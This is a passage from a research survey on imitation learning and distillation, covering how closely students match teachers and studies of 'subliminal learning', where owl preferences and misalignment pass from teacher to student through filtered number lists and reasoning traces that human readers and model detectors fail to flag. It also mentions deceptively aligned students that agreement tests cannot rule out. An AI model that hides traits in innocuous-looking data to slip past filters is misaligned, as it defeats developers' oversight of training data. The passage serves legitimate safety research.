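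In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) explains why he doubts that more data would help. When people or game-playing programs learn, their brains or networks change over a very large number of steps. An imitator trained on a record of this process normally has fixed weights, so it has to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary activity and its input text. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could find and run the original learning algorithm, but a real network can only find the nearest thing it can compute.

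Byrnes imagined removing all linear algebra from a language model's training data, then giving the finished model several textbooks on the subject. He predicted that it could not go beyond what the books contain, because each concept depends on others that it doesn't understand either. One commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself, in language suited to its own abilities, and build on them as it read them back. Byrnes answered that the model would read these notes just as it read the textbooks, with the same unchanged weights. He admitted that a language model could in principle imitate any computer by writing out each step, so he and the commenter disagreed about whether training would ever find a practical way to learn from notes. Neither offered a measurement, and Byrnes wrote that nobody had run the experiment.

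Wyeth agreed that current imitators are not faithful enough and that learning from text in their context window is too limited, but he expected progress to fix this. He argued that AI systems will be much less dangerous if they never learn to cope with situations unlike their training data, and he saw no reason why imitation should lag far behind if they do. Byrnes objected that other methods could succeed where imitation fails. If no human had ever played Go, there would be no one to imitate, but the program AlphaZero could still master the game by playing against itself. This is a good reply to the claim that progress must carry over to imitation, but it doesn't show that progress won't carry over.

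Engineers could instead train an imitator and then keep changing its weights with another method. Byrnes pointed out that the safety argument would no longer apply, because it covers systems trained only to imitate. His example is a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then learns to maximise its score, it will soon stop being kind.

Wyeth said he meant a different kind of system, one that changes its weights as it works but has learned how to change them only by imitating people who learn. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if engineers began with a family of learning algorithms that included the human one. He then asked why they wouldn't run a million such copies at 100 times human speed and skip the rest of the plan. Wyeth replied that a copy might not stay faithful for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what a faithful copy would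 do after that long, since no person has lived 1,000 years.

### From Elo 2,500 to 3,500

Byrnes suggested a test with AlphaZero's chess version. Engineers would train it by self-play to an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and stop. They would then train a transformer on the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement from 0 to 2,500, freeze the transformer's weights and see whether it could keep improving to 3,500. A player rated 2,500 can expect to score about 0.3 per cent of the points against one rated 3,500.

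Byrnes was confident that a copy could not learn as its teacher does, and Wyeth at first called this claim "certainly false". Byrnes later explained that he had been thinking of current methods. He said a future imitator could learn this way if it had the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would.

Gwern Branwen argued that Byrnes overestimates how hard it is to get a network to search. A Go board with an estimated value for each point takes a few hundred tokens, so a model with room for 200,000 tokens can hold about 200 boards. The model could write out its 14 best moves and 14 replies to each, then use the results to improve its first estimates. It would then update its weights to predict the improved estimates, and repeat. Gwern thought this would be inefficient but workable.

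This shows how a language model might do without a purpose-built search program, but it doesn't pass Byrnes's test, which forbids changes to the weights. Byrnes had no particular objection to the scheme and counted it as another way of updating weights. The scheme also resembles amplification and distillation on a small scale, since the written search produces better estimates than the network alone and the network is then trained to predict them.

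### The closest experiments

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on records of other programs learning. In one environment, an agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a nine-by-nine room, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The researchers trained the transformer on 2,000 learning histories to predict each action from the attempts before it. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next on mostly unseen tasks and came close to the best possible score. A transformer trained only on expert runs failed to learn in most environments. The copy usually learned in fewer attempts than the original algorithm, but the original reached a slightly higher final score.

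Sam Marks, in *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* (2022), questions whether the transformer had copied a learning algorithm at all. He focuses on a simpler room in which the agent only has to find a hidden goal. One successful attempt reveals where the goal is, so the transformer could do well by wandering until it gets a reward and then returning to the same place. He would be more impressed if a model trained on this room learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes. Laskin and colleagues do report one change of conditions, in a slot-machine task where the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms in training and on even-numbered arms in the test. The copy did nearly as well as the original algorithm, which is modest evidence that it was doing something more general than remembering where the rewards were.

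The transformer also can learn only from the attempts that fit in its context. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) added a second network that compresses older experience into a memory of fixed size. In their slot-machine test, the model made 50 pulls, went through a series of meaningless steps and then made 50 more pulls. After training with 50 meaningless steps, it still retained what it had learned when there were 200, while an ordinary version with a long context got much worse. The tasks were limited to slot machines, small mazes and simulated robot arms, and in the key-and-door maze the weakness of the original algorithm limited the copy.

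These results don't answer Byrnes's question, because Laskin and colleagues trained their transformer on histories that ran until the original algorithm had mastered its task, and so included late improvement. Ma and colleagues prove that an ideal student would match the original algorithm on every history that the algorithm could produce in training. But if the records stop at Elo 2,500, they contain no histories of stronger play, so the loss doesn't constrain what the student does when given one.

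A decisive version would cut off the records partway and test whether the copy kept improving beyond the best play in them. It should also include a second copy trained only on games at the 2,500 level, to show whether the record of learning added anything. If the first copy reached 3,500 with frozen weights, Byrnes would be wrong about chess. If it failed, Wyeth could still be right about imitators that change their own weights, so researchers would also have to test imitators that do this by a rule learned only from the records. Collecting the data could take thousands of training runs, according to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), which also notes that the ability to learn from context can fade as training continues.

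Chess also has a fixed goal, so success there wouldn't show that a person's values survive months of learning. To test that, researchers could have a person and their copy study the same unfamiliar subject separately, then compare what they learned and which requests they would refuse.

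## Experiments that measure how closely students match teachers

Most measurements of fidelity come from image classifiers, which are easy to compare because each picks one label per picture. Ordinary training usually leaves clear differences between a student and its teacher, even when the student could match the teacher exactly.

### Two measures of agreement

Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer. Two accurate models can still have low agreement. Suppose that each gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right. If they make identical mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on different inputs, they disagree on 200 of them, or 20 per cent. For models with accuracies $a$ and $b$,

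$$|a-b|\;\le\;\text{disagreement}\;\le\;(1-a)+(1-b)$$

Stanton and colleagues use these limits to show how agreement can mislead. Suppose three separately trained models have accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60 per cent of inputs, while the middle one must agree with the best on at least 70 per cent. The middle model agrees more often because it is right more often, even though it was not trained to copy the best one. Stanton and colleagues therefore also train a control student, using the same procedure but a different teacher. If the control agrees with the original teacher as often as the real student does, the agreement comes from competence rather than copying.

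Their other measure is the forward KL divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over the test inputs. It can rank students very differently from a comparison of top answers. Suppose a teacher refuses a request with probability 0.51 and answers it with probability 0.49. A student that refuses with probability 0.99 has the same top answer as the teacher, but the KL divergence is 1.57. If a second student refuses with probability 0.49, its top answer is different, but the divergence is only 0.0008. When both models sample their replies from these probabilities, the second student behaves almost exactly like the teacher.

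### Students that could have matched their teachers

Stanton and colleagues relied mainly on self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture. A perfect copy is then possible, because a student with the teacher's weights would be one. To get the closest copies they could, they trained students only on the teacher's probabilities, without the correct labels.

In one easy case, the student matched its teacher closely. The teacher, a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, had an accuracy of about 85 per cent. It was distilled into a network with the same architecture using several hundred thousand images of handwritten characters, and the two agreed on more than 99 per cent of test digits.

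Agreement was much lower with a larger network, a ResNet-56, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. It stayed below 80 per cent on test images even after the researchers added their largest set of synthetic images. With little extra data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as its agreement with the teacher rose. When the teacher was an ensemble, meaning several networks whose predictions are averaged, agreement and accuracy rose together, but a large gap between student and teacher remained. The control students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as the students trained to copy it.

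Results were similar on other datasets. Students agreed with their teachers 85.5 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and 86.5 per cent of the time when judging whether film reviews were positive. Agreement rose to 88.4 and 90.8 per cent respectively when the teachers were ensembles of five networks. Doubling the student's depth added only two or three percentage points on CIFAR-100, so a lack of capacity was not the main cause of the disagreement.

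### Too little data or failed optimisation

That left two explanations. Either a faithful student and an unfaithful one could fit the training data equally well, as with the bank's missing request, or training failed to find the faithful student.

To test whether more varied images would help students match their teachers, the researchers rotated, recoloured or blended the originals. The best of these methods reached 86 per cent agreement with an ensemble of five networks. Ordinary flips and crops reached 84.5 per cent at the same temperature, so the extra variety helped very little. The researchers also split CIFAR-100 in half, trained the teacher on one half and trained some students only on images the teacher had never seen. This raised agreement slightly, but only to about 85 per cent at best.

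The evidence for failed optimisation was stronger. Students often disagreed with their teachers even on the images used for distillation. Agreement on the training data was 95 per cent with 50,000 synthetic images added, and it fell to 60 per cent in self-distillation with the heaviest alterations. More varied data help identify the right solution, but they also make it harder for training to reach that solution.

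A simpler experiment used a smaller network, ResNet-20. The student agreed with its teacher on 79 per cent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000 passes, far more than engineers normally use. Another optimiser did worse. The researchers then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. Training settled on a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25 per cent or less, but agreement jumped to nearly 100 per cent when the share was 37.5 per cent. Starting students from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no measurable difference to agreement on test images.

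Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning, discussed earlier, doesn't cover this case because it assumes that training finds the candidate that fits the demonstrations best. Here a perfect candidate existed, but training didn't find it. More examples don't solve that problem, and in these experiments they made it harder.

*Why does Knowledge Distillation Work?* (2024) treats low fidelity as a normal characteristic of distillation rather than a fault. In its experiments, when the training images were altered more strongly, the networks in a teacher ensemble focused on less similar parts of each picture. Students also overfitted less and matched the ensemble less closely. The paper's view is reasonable if accuracy is the only goal. It is less helpful to someone who distils a model to keep its caution, because low fidelity covers both useful and harmful departures from the teacher.

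### Properties that carry over besides accuracy

A student can learn something particular to its teacher even when their overall agreement is low. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) compared distilled students with students of the same design trained without a teacher, and looked for several specific resemblances to the teacher.

In one test, researchers trained a teacher on images with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to ignore colour changes. The students saw only images with ordinary colours. When the researchers altered the colours of test images, the teacher kept its answer 92.5 per cent of the time, a student trained independently 71.3 per cent and a student distilled on the teacher's probabilities 82.1 per cent. The distilled student had therefore acquired about half of the teacher's advantage over the independent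 student without training on any altered images. Students of a teacher that had not learned to ignore colour did considerably worse.

Students also picked up their teachers' weaknesses. The researchers made small changes to images to fool a particular teacher. These images fooled an independent student 44.2 per cent of the time and distilled students 48 to 52 per cent. In a check with another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally, so distillation hadn't simply made the students easier to fool. In another experiment, a teacher judged gender from photographs of faces and was less accurate for one racial group. A student trained without the teacher on a more suitable set of faces did about equally well for every group. When the student was distilled from the teacher on the same faces, its overall accuracy rose,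 but it improved less for that group.

Ojha and colleagues explain these results with a simple linear model. Suppose a teacher scores each input $x$, which has $m$ features, as $z=w\cdot x+b$, and answers yes if the score is positive. A student that sees only the answers could learn many different rules. A student that must match the scores has to satisfy

$$w_s\cdot x_i+b_s=z_i\qquad\text{for every example } i$$

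With $m+1$ suitably independent examples, the only solution is the teacher's $w$ and $b$. If there are two features, three such examples determine what the student does on every input, even inputs very different from those examples. A similar effect may explain why Hinton and colleagues' student recognised the digit 3 without having seen one.

Such simple equations don't describe deep networks, but part of the effect still appears in them. The researchers trained a teacher on grey digits, coloured digits and digits pasted on photographs, then distilled it using only the grey ones. They measured how closely the boundaries between each student's answers matched the teacher's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On coloured digits, a student trained independently scored 0.42, and one trained on the teacher's probabilities scored 0.67.

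The transfer depends on the pair of models. When the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network, an architecture often used for images, images made to fool the teacher were no more likely to fool the distilled student than an independently trained one. The distilled student did become more resistant to colour changes, but less so than when both models were convolutional.

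Ojha and colleagues confirm that distillation adds little to student-teacher agreement on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They found larger gains on drawings and other altered images, including a rise from 12 to 30 per cent on pictures reduced to edges, possibly because there was more room for improvement. An independent student agreed with the teacher on about 75 per cent of ordinary pictures but only 40 per cent of sketches. Even so, 30 per cent agreement on images unlike the training data is far too low for anyone who needs the student to behave like its teacher.

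### Comparing a teacher with no teacher at all

A student's accuracy can improve without any copying. Correct labels put all the probability on one answer. A teacher's probabilities are less extreme, and softer targets of any sort can stop a network from becoming overconfident. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) separates the effect of copying the teacher from the effect of softer targets. The version revised in 2026 covers more than 4,000 trained models for images, sound and text.

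In the main experiments, every model has the same architecture and starts from the same initial weights as the teacher. The distilled student trains on a mixture of the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, in which the teacher has a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. There are two controls:

- **No teacher:** the model trains on the correct labels alone and sees the data in a different order from the teacher.
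- **Random control:** the model trains like the distilled student, but a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability, replaces the teacher's.

The researchers call transfer statistically supported only if the student is significantly closer to the teacher than both controls are on most of their similarity measures. They correct the tests for the number of measures, because with enough measures some would favour the student by chance. Transfer that is statistically supported can still be tiny, and they call such transfer marginal.

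The table gives results for one teacher per task. Disagreement is the share of test inputs on which a model's top answer differs from the teacher's. The disagreement column shows distilled students with $\alpha=0.9$, while the random-control and accuracy columns show the best result across values of $\alpha$.

| Task | Disagreement: no teacher | Disagreement: random control | Disagreement: distilled | Accuracy: random control | Accuracy: distilled |
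|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Photographs | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% | 60.7% | 60.5% |
| Photographs, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| Shakespeare, predicting the next character | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 57.8% | 58.3% |

In the first two rows, learning from a real teacher hardly makes the student match it more closely. The effect is much clearer in the third and fifth rows. In four of the five rows, the most accurate model learned from a uniform distribution that contained no information about the task. An engineer who saw only the gain in accuracy could easily conclude that the student had learned from its teacher.

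### Whether errors carry over more easily

Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured agreement separately for cases where the teacher was right and cases where it was wrong. On the Shakespeare text, distillation raised agreement by up to about 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 points where it was right. They found the same imbalance in images and sound wherever transfer was more than marginal, and it usually grew with the weight given to the teacher.

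Students probably gain more agreement on the teacher's errors partly because there is more room for agreement to rise there, as in Ojha and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and altered pictures. Models trained on correct labels already tend to agree with the teacher where it is right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one such model, used as a control, agrees with the teacher on 95 per cent of the inputs the teacher gets right and 40 per cent of those it gets wrong. A student that closes half of each gap gains 2.5 points on the first group and 30 on the second, although it copies both equally well. The larger gain on errors therefore doesn't show that errors are easier to copy than correct answers.

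It does show that students copy errors, and the training objective explains how. With the correct label $y$, the teacher's probabilities $q$ and the student's $p$, training pushes each answer's score until

$$p(k)=(1-\alpha)\,y(k)+\alpha\,q(k)$$

Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. With $\alpha=0.5$, the student's targets are 0.3 and 0.7, so it should get the answer right. With $\alpha=0.9$, the targets are 0.54 and 0.46, so it should repeat the teacher's mistake.

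The researchers demonstrated this by training a teacher on a Shakespeare text in which they had changed every "the" to "tha". They counted how often models continued "th" with an "a" rather than an "e". The share with an "a" was 61 per cent for the teacher and 14 per cent for a control trained without a teacher, whose "a"s presumably came from words such as "that". For distilled students, the share was 14 per cent with $\alpha=0.1$, 25 per cent with 0.5 and 56 per cent with 0.9. Many methods of distilling a language model use no separate correct labels, which is the same as setting $\alpha$ to 1, so nothing in the training data would counteract such a habit.

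Mason-Williams and colleagues agree with Stanton and colleagues that students often resemble their teachers little more than suitable controls do, and that better accuracy is poor evidence of copying. They disagree about the cause. Stanton and colleagues regard distillation as a reasonable method, but one where optimisation fails to make the student match the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation works mostly by softening the targets, and that what it does transfer leans towards the teacher's mistakes.

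The two studies also disagree about temperature. Raising it from 1 to 4 improved agreement in Stanton and colleagues' image experiments, but higher temperatures mostly weakened transfer in Mason-Williams and colleagues' later study. The studies trained their students differently. Stanton and colleagues left out the correct labels, and their teachers were almost certain of their answers on the training images, so the small probabilities needed amplifying. Mason-Williams and colleagues always kept some weight on the correct labels, which limits how closely a student can match a teacher that is often wrong. Their results therefore don't overturn the evidence for failed optimisation. Mason-Williams and colleagues' language models were also tiny by present standards and predicted single characters, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a modern assistant.

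### Style without ability in language models

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from the web. In blind comparisons, paid raters judged about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

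The copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model before imitation training did so 13 per cent of the time and the most heavily trained copy did so 81 per cent of the time, close to the 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The copy also matched ChatGPT's authoritative tone. But on a test of factual questions, the largest model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the copy explained a machine-learning method with the same layout as ChatGPT but got almost everything wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such mistakes.

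Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data. It was about a thousandth the size of the model's original training data, so it could change how the model presented information but added little knowledge. Narrower training worked much better. Training the same model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling the test raised its score from 20 to 27, closing more than half of the gap. Using a larger base model also helped far more than adding conversations.

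Newer results contradict the broad conclusion that imitation can't transfer ability. In the Qwen figures that Thinking Machines cites, a small reasoning model scored higher in competition mathematics after distillation than after reinforcement learning. This fits the more specific findings of 2023, since the training concentrated on the kind of problem in the test and base models are now much stronger than they were then. Copying has also grown in scale. Anthropic says other laboratories collected 16 million exchanges from Claude, well over a hundred times the number of conversations Gudibande and colleagues used.

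A high score in mathematics does not show that a student matches its teacher, because two models can reach the same correct answer by different reasoning and may share no habits outside mathematics. Similar style is also poor evidence, because a student can pick up its teacher's careful tone long before it has the knowledge to tell which claims need caution.

### Inferring dispositions from agreement

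Suppose the bank tests its student on 10,000 ordinary conversations and finds no disagreement with the teacher. The bank can then be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on fewer than 3 in 10,000 such conversations. But if callers ask about someone else's card only once in 100,000 conversations, the test has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a request, so a student that always gives out other people's card information would probably pass.

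To find such a student, it is better to choose cases where different dispositions would lead to different answers, as Ojha and colleagues did when they altered colours, than to pay for a larger test of the same kind. For example, the bank could ask for a delivery address, which a student with too narrow a rule would give out. It should report agreement on such requests separately, because a few hundred refusals would barely affect an average over 10,000 conversations.

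A control is just as important here. Many assistants would refuse to disclose an address, so a student may agree with the teacher on that request without having learned it from the teacher. Agreement on unusual choices or mistakes is stronger evidence of copying, just as shared odd errors on an exam are more suspicious than shared correct answers. The bank also needs to know how often the teacher gives the same answer when asked twice, since no student should be expected to match the teacher more often than that.

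Low agreement can also be misleading. Two equally cautious assistants may word their refusals differently, or respond differently to borderline requests where the teacher's own answers vary. Disagreements matter when they form a pattern, such as the student being more willing to help whenever a request sounds routine. Tests of this kind can expose a student that has learned too narrow a rule, but they can't rule out the deceptively aligned student described earlier.

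## Experiments in which students pick up traits the data do not mention

After training on pictures in ordinary colours, some of the distilled image classifiers had picked up their teacher's resistance to colour changes. Language models can pick up much odder traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained students on lists of numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for owls, and the students developed the same preference.

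### The owl experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers take a model such as GPT-4.1 and tell one copy of it, in its instructions, that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers, with answers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discards every answer that breaks a strict format, so no words remain.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers. This student never sees the instruction about owls.
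5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, because training on numbers might by itself change which animal a model names. Those students named that animal or tree only 12 per cent of the time.

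Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filter had missed any sign of the trait. They read many of the lists and found none. They also asked language models to detect the trait, in some cases after showing them examples, but the models could not do so reliably.

### Harmful traits, code and reasoning

Misalignment transferred in the same way. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The animal preferences also transferred through computer code.

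In the most realistic test, Cloud and colleagues trained a student on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems. The teacher had learned to write insecure code, which had made it misaligned more generally. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Developers often generate data with one model, filter out anything objectionable and train another model on the rest. These results suggest that filtering the text may not be enough to stop misalignment from passing to the student.

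The effect is less reliable than the owl result might suggest. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing a teacher to have a preference produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Transfer also failed when the trait was a claim, "AI is superior to humans", instead of a preference for an animal.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs does not move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. With squared error as the loss, a simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows:

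1. Teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$. Training on the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$.
2. This can change the teacher's outputs on any input, including lists of numbers. On an input $x$ the change is about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight.
3. The student still has the weights $\theta_0$, so its outputs on $x$ differ from the teacher's by about $J\delta$. One step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$.
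4. The inner product of the two movements shows whether they point the same way.

$$\delta\cdot\big(\eta J^\top J\delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher took a gradient step on questions about owls, a small step by the student also lowers the loss on those questions or leaves it unchanged.

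A model with only two weights illustrates this guarantee and its limits. Its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Let the input $(1,0)$ stand for a question about animals and $(1,2)$ for a list of numbers. Training on the animal question moves the teacher's weights to $(1,0)$. The student is then trained to match the teacher's output of 1 on the number list, and a step of size 0.1 moves its weights to $(0.1,0.2)$. Its output on the animal question rises from 0 to 0.1, although it never trained on that question. But on another input, $(1,-1)$, the student's output falls from 0 to −0.1, further from the teacher's output of 1, even though the student's weights have moved closer to the teacher's.

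The theorem covers one small step of plain gradient descent, whereas real training takes many steps and usually rescales them. It also assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly. Sampled numbers represent those outputs only on average, and discarding some answers can change the average. More importantly, the theorem is about a teacher whose weights have changed. In the main owl experiment, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum size for the effect or show that transfer is impossible between models with different starting weights.

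Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues had left only the threes out of their student's training data, but this student was trained on no pictures of digits and on none of the teacher's outputs for digits. It still learned to classify digits by matching the teacher's other outputs, having started from the same weights as the teacher.

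### Which numbers carry the trait

The theorem doesn't explain how a number could affect an answer about owls. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose that certain tokens are entangled. *Was It Owl a Dream* explains the idea: a model has fewer internal dimensions than tokens to choose from, so some unrelated tokens become linked. Making "owl" more likely would then make certain numbers more likely, and training on those numbers would make "owl" more likely.

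If a simple link between tokens transmits the trait, removing the linked numbers from the data should stop the transfer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, cite a test by Schrodi and colleagues in which students still acquired the trait without those numbers. Blank and colleagues add that such a link should also make the student answer "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, but the student doesn't.

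Some evidence supports entanglement. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers gave a teacher a favourite digit and trained a student on the teacher's number lists. They then replaced the vector that the student uses to score that digit with others that overlapped to varying degrees with the vectors of related tokens. The preference disappeared when there was no overlap and generally grew as the overlap increased. But the trait was itself a preference for a number, so the result may not extend to a preference for owls.

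The word "link" also covers several claims, as *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out. An animal and a number may become more likely together, or the vectors the model uses to score them may point in similar directions. Researchers may be able to read the animal from the model's internal state, or they may show that this state controls the answer. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

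Schrodi and colleagues offered another account, based on divergence tokens, the few places in a list where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. If they are right, most of the data is irrelevant to transfer, and ignoring those few places during training should prevent it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ignoring them did prevent transfer.

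However, some models still pick up the trait when the numbers are no longer in their original order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, a family of small open models, these lists produced 40 to 92 per cent as much transfer as the teacher's own lists. In OLMo, another open family, they produced only 5 to 36 per cent as much. Earlier studies had shuffled a teacher's numbers among its answers and found that transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. Models therefore seem to differ in how much transfer depends on which numbers appear and how much on their order.

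### A direction inside the model

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not how it turns into a preference. Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal activations. They calculate the teacher's vector as the average change in activations $h$ that the instruction causes:

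$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction},x)-h(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big]$$

To test whether this vector carries the trait, researchers removed it from a teacher that still had its instruction, which eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Adding the vector to a teacher without the instruction was enough to cause transfer. In the student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait.

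The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that students usually acquired a preference for those that the vector could make a model prefer, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had an effect. But Tang and colleagues found that a similar relationship in Pythia disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Blank and colleagues don't claim that a single vector explains everything.

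Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, concentrate on how small signals add up during training. They score each of the teacher's answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much likelier the trait instruction makes it:

$$G(x,y)=\log P(y\mid \text{trait},x)-\log P(y\mid \text{neutral},x)$$

Averaged over answers from the biased teacher, this gap equals a KL divergence, so it is never negative. Suppose a certain number appears 10 per cent of the time normally and 11 per cent of the time when the teacher is biased towards owls. The average gap is only about 0.0005 per number, too small to notice in one list. But over 10,000 lists of ten numbers, the gap would total about 54, which is overwhelming evidence of the bias.

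Unlike other accounts, this one predicts that the effect of any one example may be hard to see, but the effect of many examples should follow their gaps closely. Liu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between an example's gap and its effect in a single training step. After 200 steps on groups of examples sorted by gap, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85.

They also sorted the teacher's answers into six groups of 10,000 and trained a student on each. In Qwen, students trained on the groups with large gaps showed a much stronger owl preference than those trained on the groups with small gaps. In Llama, only the group with the largest gaps had an advantage. Restraining movement along the trait direction during training weakened transfer, which is further evidence that this movement contributes to it. This account is compatible with the steering vector explanation because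 it describes how a student might learn such a vector.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared some of these explanations on the same students. For each pair of traits, they measured how much training on numbers from a teacher with one trait raised the student's preference for the other. In eight experiments with numbers, measures based on entangled numbers correlated with the actual transfer at between −0.13 and 0.28, while a measure based on steering with the teacher's vector correlated at between 0.35 and 0.81. This favours the explanations based on a direction, at least for simple preferences in models with a shared starting point.

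### Why more data can strengthen the effect

Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on a particular way of training. Most of these students were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 addition has only 8,000. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

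Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while full fine-tuning produced no transfer. They concluded that the phenomenon is an artefact of LoRA.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they chose a suitable learning rate for each rank, transfer fell as the rank of the added weights rose. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when all its weights were trained. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened transfer, although engineers often use such penalties to prevent unwanted changes.

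More data had the same effect if the examples were new. With full training, the student needed orders of magnitude more examples to acquire the trait than with a rank-2 LoRA. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full training in a small Pythia model, so transfer does not require LoRA, although LoRA can make the effect much stronger.

Feng and colleagues suggest that limiting how a student's weights can change and training it on a large dataset both favour simple solutions. A student that can change all its weights may learn many small habits about numbers separately. If it can make only a few kinds of change, or has to fit a great many examples, the simplest way to reproduce those habits may be to adopt the preference behind them. This remains a hypothesis, and the amount of restriction that best passes on a trait may depend on how complicated the trait is.

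Training the student on more numbers from an owl-loving teacher strengthens its preference for owls, whereas more data would reduce the failure caused by the bank's missing request. Engineers can't detect the problem from the training loss, because the loss falls as the student matches the teacher more closely, whether or not they want the trait being copied.

### Whether teacher and student must share weights

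Cloud and colleagues found that animal preferences did not reliably transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to a student based on Qwen2.5. Preferences did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning needs a shared base model.

Blank and colleagues agree, and explain that different models represent the same concept in different directions. They tested OLMo and Qwen by steering each model towards a trait with its own vector and checking whether this helped it predict the other's answers. Steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, whereas steering reliably helped a model predict its own answers. The result fits their explanation, but the test doesn't measure transfer because they did not train a student of one model on data from the other.

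In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student based on Nemotron on answers from a teacher based on a different model, Qwen. The teacher was good at counting letters, but the student did not pick up this skill from the teacher's answers to other questions. The student could learn to count letters when it trained on the task directly.

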